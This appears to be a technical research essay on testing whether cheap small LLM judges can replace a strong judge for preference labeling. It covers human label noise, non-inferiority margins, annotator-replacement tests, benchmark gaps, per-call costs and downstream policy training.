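Human labels are the natural standard for human preferences, but people often disagree. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. When Baig and colleagues kept only judgements made with strong confidence after a discussion, agreement rose to 68%. Recorded discussions showed that in 17% of disagreements someone had misread the proposal, a mistake that discussion can fix. In another 21%, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, so there may have been no right answer.

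Noisy labels are especially dangerous in a non-inferiority test because they make it easier to pass. If two people are equally accurate, make independent mistakes and agree on a share a of pairs, then

measured gap = true gap × √(2a − 1)

When two human labelers agree on 77% of pairs, a true 3-point loss in accuracy appears as a 2.2-point loss. At 53% agreement it appears as 0.7 points, and at 50% the test can't distinguish between judges. A developer should shrink the margin of acceptable loss by the same factor, or collect several human labels per pair.

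Testing only on clear cases reduces noise but can hide a small judge's weakness on close ones. *TASTE* found that requiring a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals written for the same prompt, but cut the number of pairs from 58 to 18. Bellibatlu and colleagues likewise kept only preference pairs with at least two human votes and a clear majority. Suppose a small judge trails a larger one by 2 percentage points on clear pairs and 7 on close pairs. If the largest acceptable loss is 3 percentage points, the small judge would pass a test on clear pairs alone. But if half of the developer's pairs are close, it would trail by 4.5 percentage points in use.

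Using the strong judge's own verdicts as the standard is cheaper but worse, because the strong judge then scores 100% by definition and the small judge loses points whenever it is right and the strong judge is wrong. Judges can also be biased toward answers from their own model family. In *PRIMEAPE*, nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related answer model showed this bias.

Some tasks can be scored by measured outcomes instead of opinions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used experimental results to score how efficiently models designed experiments for eight AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 exceeded the human expert baseline. Designing experiments is a different skill from comparing proposals, so this result doesn't contradict the low scores in *TASTE*, but it shows that a model can do well on research judgement when the standard is an outcome. For a preference judge, the nearest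 equivalent outcome is the quality of the policy trained on its labels.

### When the strong judge is a poor standard

*TASTE* also shows why it isn't enough to compare a small judge with a strong one. Its final version has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. That includes Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents, as well as Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Opus 5.

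A small judge could match most of these models by guessing at random. The replacement test should therefore also require the strong judge to beat chance by a margin fixed in advance. Otherwise, a small judge could pass even though neither judge is useful.

Some of the errors were systematic. The models' rubric included the same instruction the researchers had, to ignore how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. But on pairs written for a single question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied on how well the proposals answered it. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies only about 23% on the 18 written for a single question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, so a fair test should include shorter prompts as well as longer ones.

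The benchmark is too small to rank judges. Each model's interval is about ±10 points, and by the formula above, 92 pairs could establish non-inferiority only with a margin of about 15 points. The estimate of human performance is also uncertain, at 77% or 83% depending on the calculation. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time or resources, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 couldn't search the web. The objection has some force, because Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest.

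### Tests for replacing human annotators

Researchers have already developed formal tests for a related decision, whether a model can replace human annotators. The best known is the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside and treat the others as the standard.
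2. For each item, check whether the model or the absent annotator agrees better with the others. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's share of wins is above the annotator's share minus an allowance, which represents the saving in money and effort.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 pairs the model and one annotator tie on 70, the model does better on 14, and the annotator does better on 16. Counting ties for both, the model scores 84% and the annotator 86%. With so few pairs, we can't rule out a true shortfall of about 11 points, so the model fails against this annotator with an allowance of 10 points and passes with one of 15. The result can therefore depend on the allowance, which works like the margin in a non-inferiority test.

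Passing means only that the model is about as good as a typical annotator, which is a low bar when annotators disagree. Before discussion, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed with a colleague 53% of the time, while a coin flip would agree 50% of the time. With an allowance of 10 points and enough items, the coin flip could pass.

The test also doesn't show whether a small judge is as good as a strong one, since both might pass. But a developer can adapt it by replacing the absent annotator with the strong judge and keeping all the people as the standard. For each pair, the developer then checks which judge agrees with more of the people. This uses the human disagreement directly instead of reducing it to a single label.

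### What existing benchmarks leave out

Running the experiment on existing labels would be much cheaper. The figures below come from *PRIMEAPE*'s survey of judge benchmarks and preference datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Source of labels | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 3,355 judgements | People | 1 |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs | Automatic | 1 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | People and automatic | 1 |
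| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 requests | People and automatic | 1 |
| *PRIMEAPE* | 2,205 pairs | People | 7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 pairs | People | 14 |

Only HelpSteer3 has 5,000 pairs. It also records ties and how strongly people preferred one answer over the other, so a developer could analyse close pairs separately from clear ones.

Most of these benchmarks also compare answers unlike those a judge evaluates in training. *PRIMEAPE* pairs answers from five models, many of them old, whereas a developer usually compares two samples from one current policy. A single overall label can hide a conflict between criteria. In 10% of *PRIMEAPE*'s comparisons, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion.

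Ties make accuracy harder to interpret. People in *PRIMEAPE* rated 95% of pairs as ties on safety and 72% on truthfulness. A rule that always gives the most common label was right 66.0% of the time, averaged over languages and criteria. Only one of the twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more accurate, at 68.8%. Any new test should report the accuracy of simple rules, such as always choosing A, choosing the longer answer, or choosing the text that shares more words with the request.

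Even careful builders can miss flaws that such rules exploit. When Bellibatlu and colleagues rebuilt their faulty benchmark, the new version's instructions at first had a wording pattern that revealed the answers. Some answers also had contradictory labels, and an attempt to balance answer lengths made one group of pairs harder than the other. They found each fault only by checking for it specifically.

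### One strong call against several small ones

Comparing judges at equal cost requires knowing their prices. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to the blogger thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Lail and Markham list lower input and output prices for three small models of an earlier generation: $1 and $5 for Claude Haiku 4.5, $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, and $0.20 and $1.25 for GPT-5.4 nano.

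Suppose a plain prompt takes 1,200 input tokens and the reply takes 10. One call to Fable 5.2 then costs

(1,200 × $8 + 10 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.010

The longer package adds a rubric and a reference answer, which bring the input to 2,000 tokens. It also adds 500 output tokens of reasoning. A call to Fable 5.2 with this package costs $0.036.

| Small judge with the longer package | Cost per call | Calls for the price of one plain strong call | Calls for the price of one strong call with the same package |
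|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.0045 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.0038 | 2.7 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.0010 | 9.8 | 35.1 |

Haiku 4.5 costs an eighth as much per token as Fable 5.2, but its longer package uses up most of that saving. Two Haiku calls, one for each order of the responses, cost almost as much as one plain call to Fable 5.2. If Haiku wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning, a single call would cost $0.012, which is more than the plain Fable call. The experiment should therefore report accuracy at several budgets, with each judge using its best package for that budget. It should also include small models from more than one company. On RewardBench 2, Haiku 4.5 with criteria and eight scores reached 85.8%, compared with 83.6% for GPT-5.4 with the same additions at about four times the cost.

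Human labels would cost much more than the judge calls. Running Fable 5.2 with all eight packages on 5,000 pairs in both orders takes 80,000 calls and costs under $3,000 on these assumptions. Three human labels per pair would cost $15,000 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar each. Annotators for *PRIMEAPE* earned an average of $25 an hour and took 12 minutes per pair, though they also explained their verdicts on five criteria. At that rate, each label would cost $5 and the full set $75,000.

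Replacing Fable 5.2 with GPT-5.4 mini saves about 6.5 cents per pair when both use the longer package and judge each pair in both orders. On a dataset the size of LLM-jp's, that is about $10,000, which is less than the cheaper set of human labels costs. A developer with one dataset would do better to use existing labels or pay for the strong judge. The full test makes sense for a developer who relabels often or a group that publishes the result for others to use.

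### Training policies on the labels

The next stage needs only the best package for each judge. The developer trains one set of policies on the strong judge's labels and another on the small judge's, from the same starting model and the same pairs of answers. A third set is trained on the small judge's labels with its plain prompt, to show whether better prompting improved the policies as well as the labels. People then compare the policies' answers to new requests without knowing which policy wrote each one.

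A fourth set of policies should learn from random labels. If these turn out nearly as good as the others, label quality has little effect on the results, and a tie between the two judges wouldn't show that the small one can replace the larger one. This is a risk because reversing every label barely changed Geng and colleagues' average.

With a 3-point margin, the policy trained on the small judge's labels must win at least 47% of comparisons with the strong judge's policy, counting ties as half. If the policies are equally good, about 2,200 comparisons would be enough to show this for one pair. But training twice on the same labels can produce different policies, and more comparisons won't reduce that variation. Each judge's labels therefore need several training runs, and the confidence interval has to account for the variation between runs.

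The developer should compare the two judges twice, once with equal numbers of labels and once with equal spending. The first comparison isolates the quality of the labels. The second lets the cheaper judge label more pairs, provided that the budget also covers generating the answers in those pairs and training on them. The developer should also do a long reinforcement learning run to see whether a policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

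### Which results would count for or against replacement

The strongest evidence that better prompts help would be a small judge that falls short of the margin with its plain prompt but passes with a better one, on both labels and policies, at a lower total cost. If it already passes with the plain prompt, it can replace the strong judge, but not because of better prompting. A small judge doesn't pass if its labels meet the margin only when the strong judge's prompt is untuned.

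Testing the labels and testing the policies may give different results. If the labels pass but the policies fail, the small judge probably makes systematic errors that training amplifies, and it shouldn't replace the strong one. If the labels fail but the policies pass, and policies trained on random labels are clearly worse, the small judge is good enough for that training method and starting model. This result may not hold for a stronger policy, whose answers would be closer in quality.

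If the entire interval for the policies lies below the margin, even with the best package and equal spending, the small judge cannot replace the larger one for the tested models and prompts. If the interval crosses the margin, the question is still open and more data is needed.

The most likely result may be that the small judge passes on some kinds of request and fails on others. For example, it might pass on mathematics with a reference answer and on precise instructions with a checklist, but fail on open-ended writing. The developer can claim such a partial pass only if they named the categories before the test. If the small judge is exactly at the margin in five categories, it has about a 12% chance of passing at least one by luck. Using 99% intervals instead of 95% ones lowers that chance to about 2.5%, but raises the number of pairs needed for a 3-point margin to about 3,200 per category,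 or 16,000 in all.
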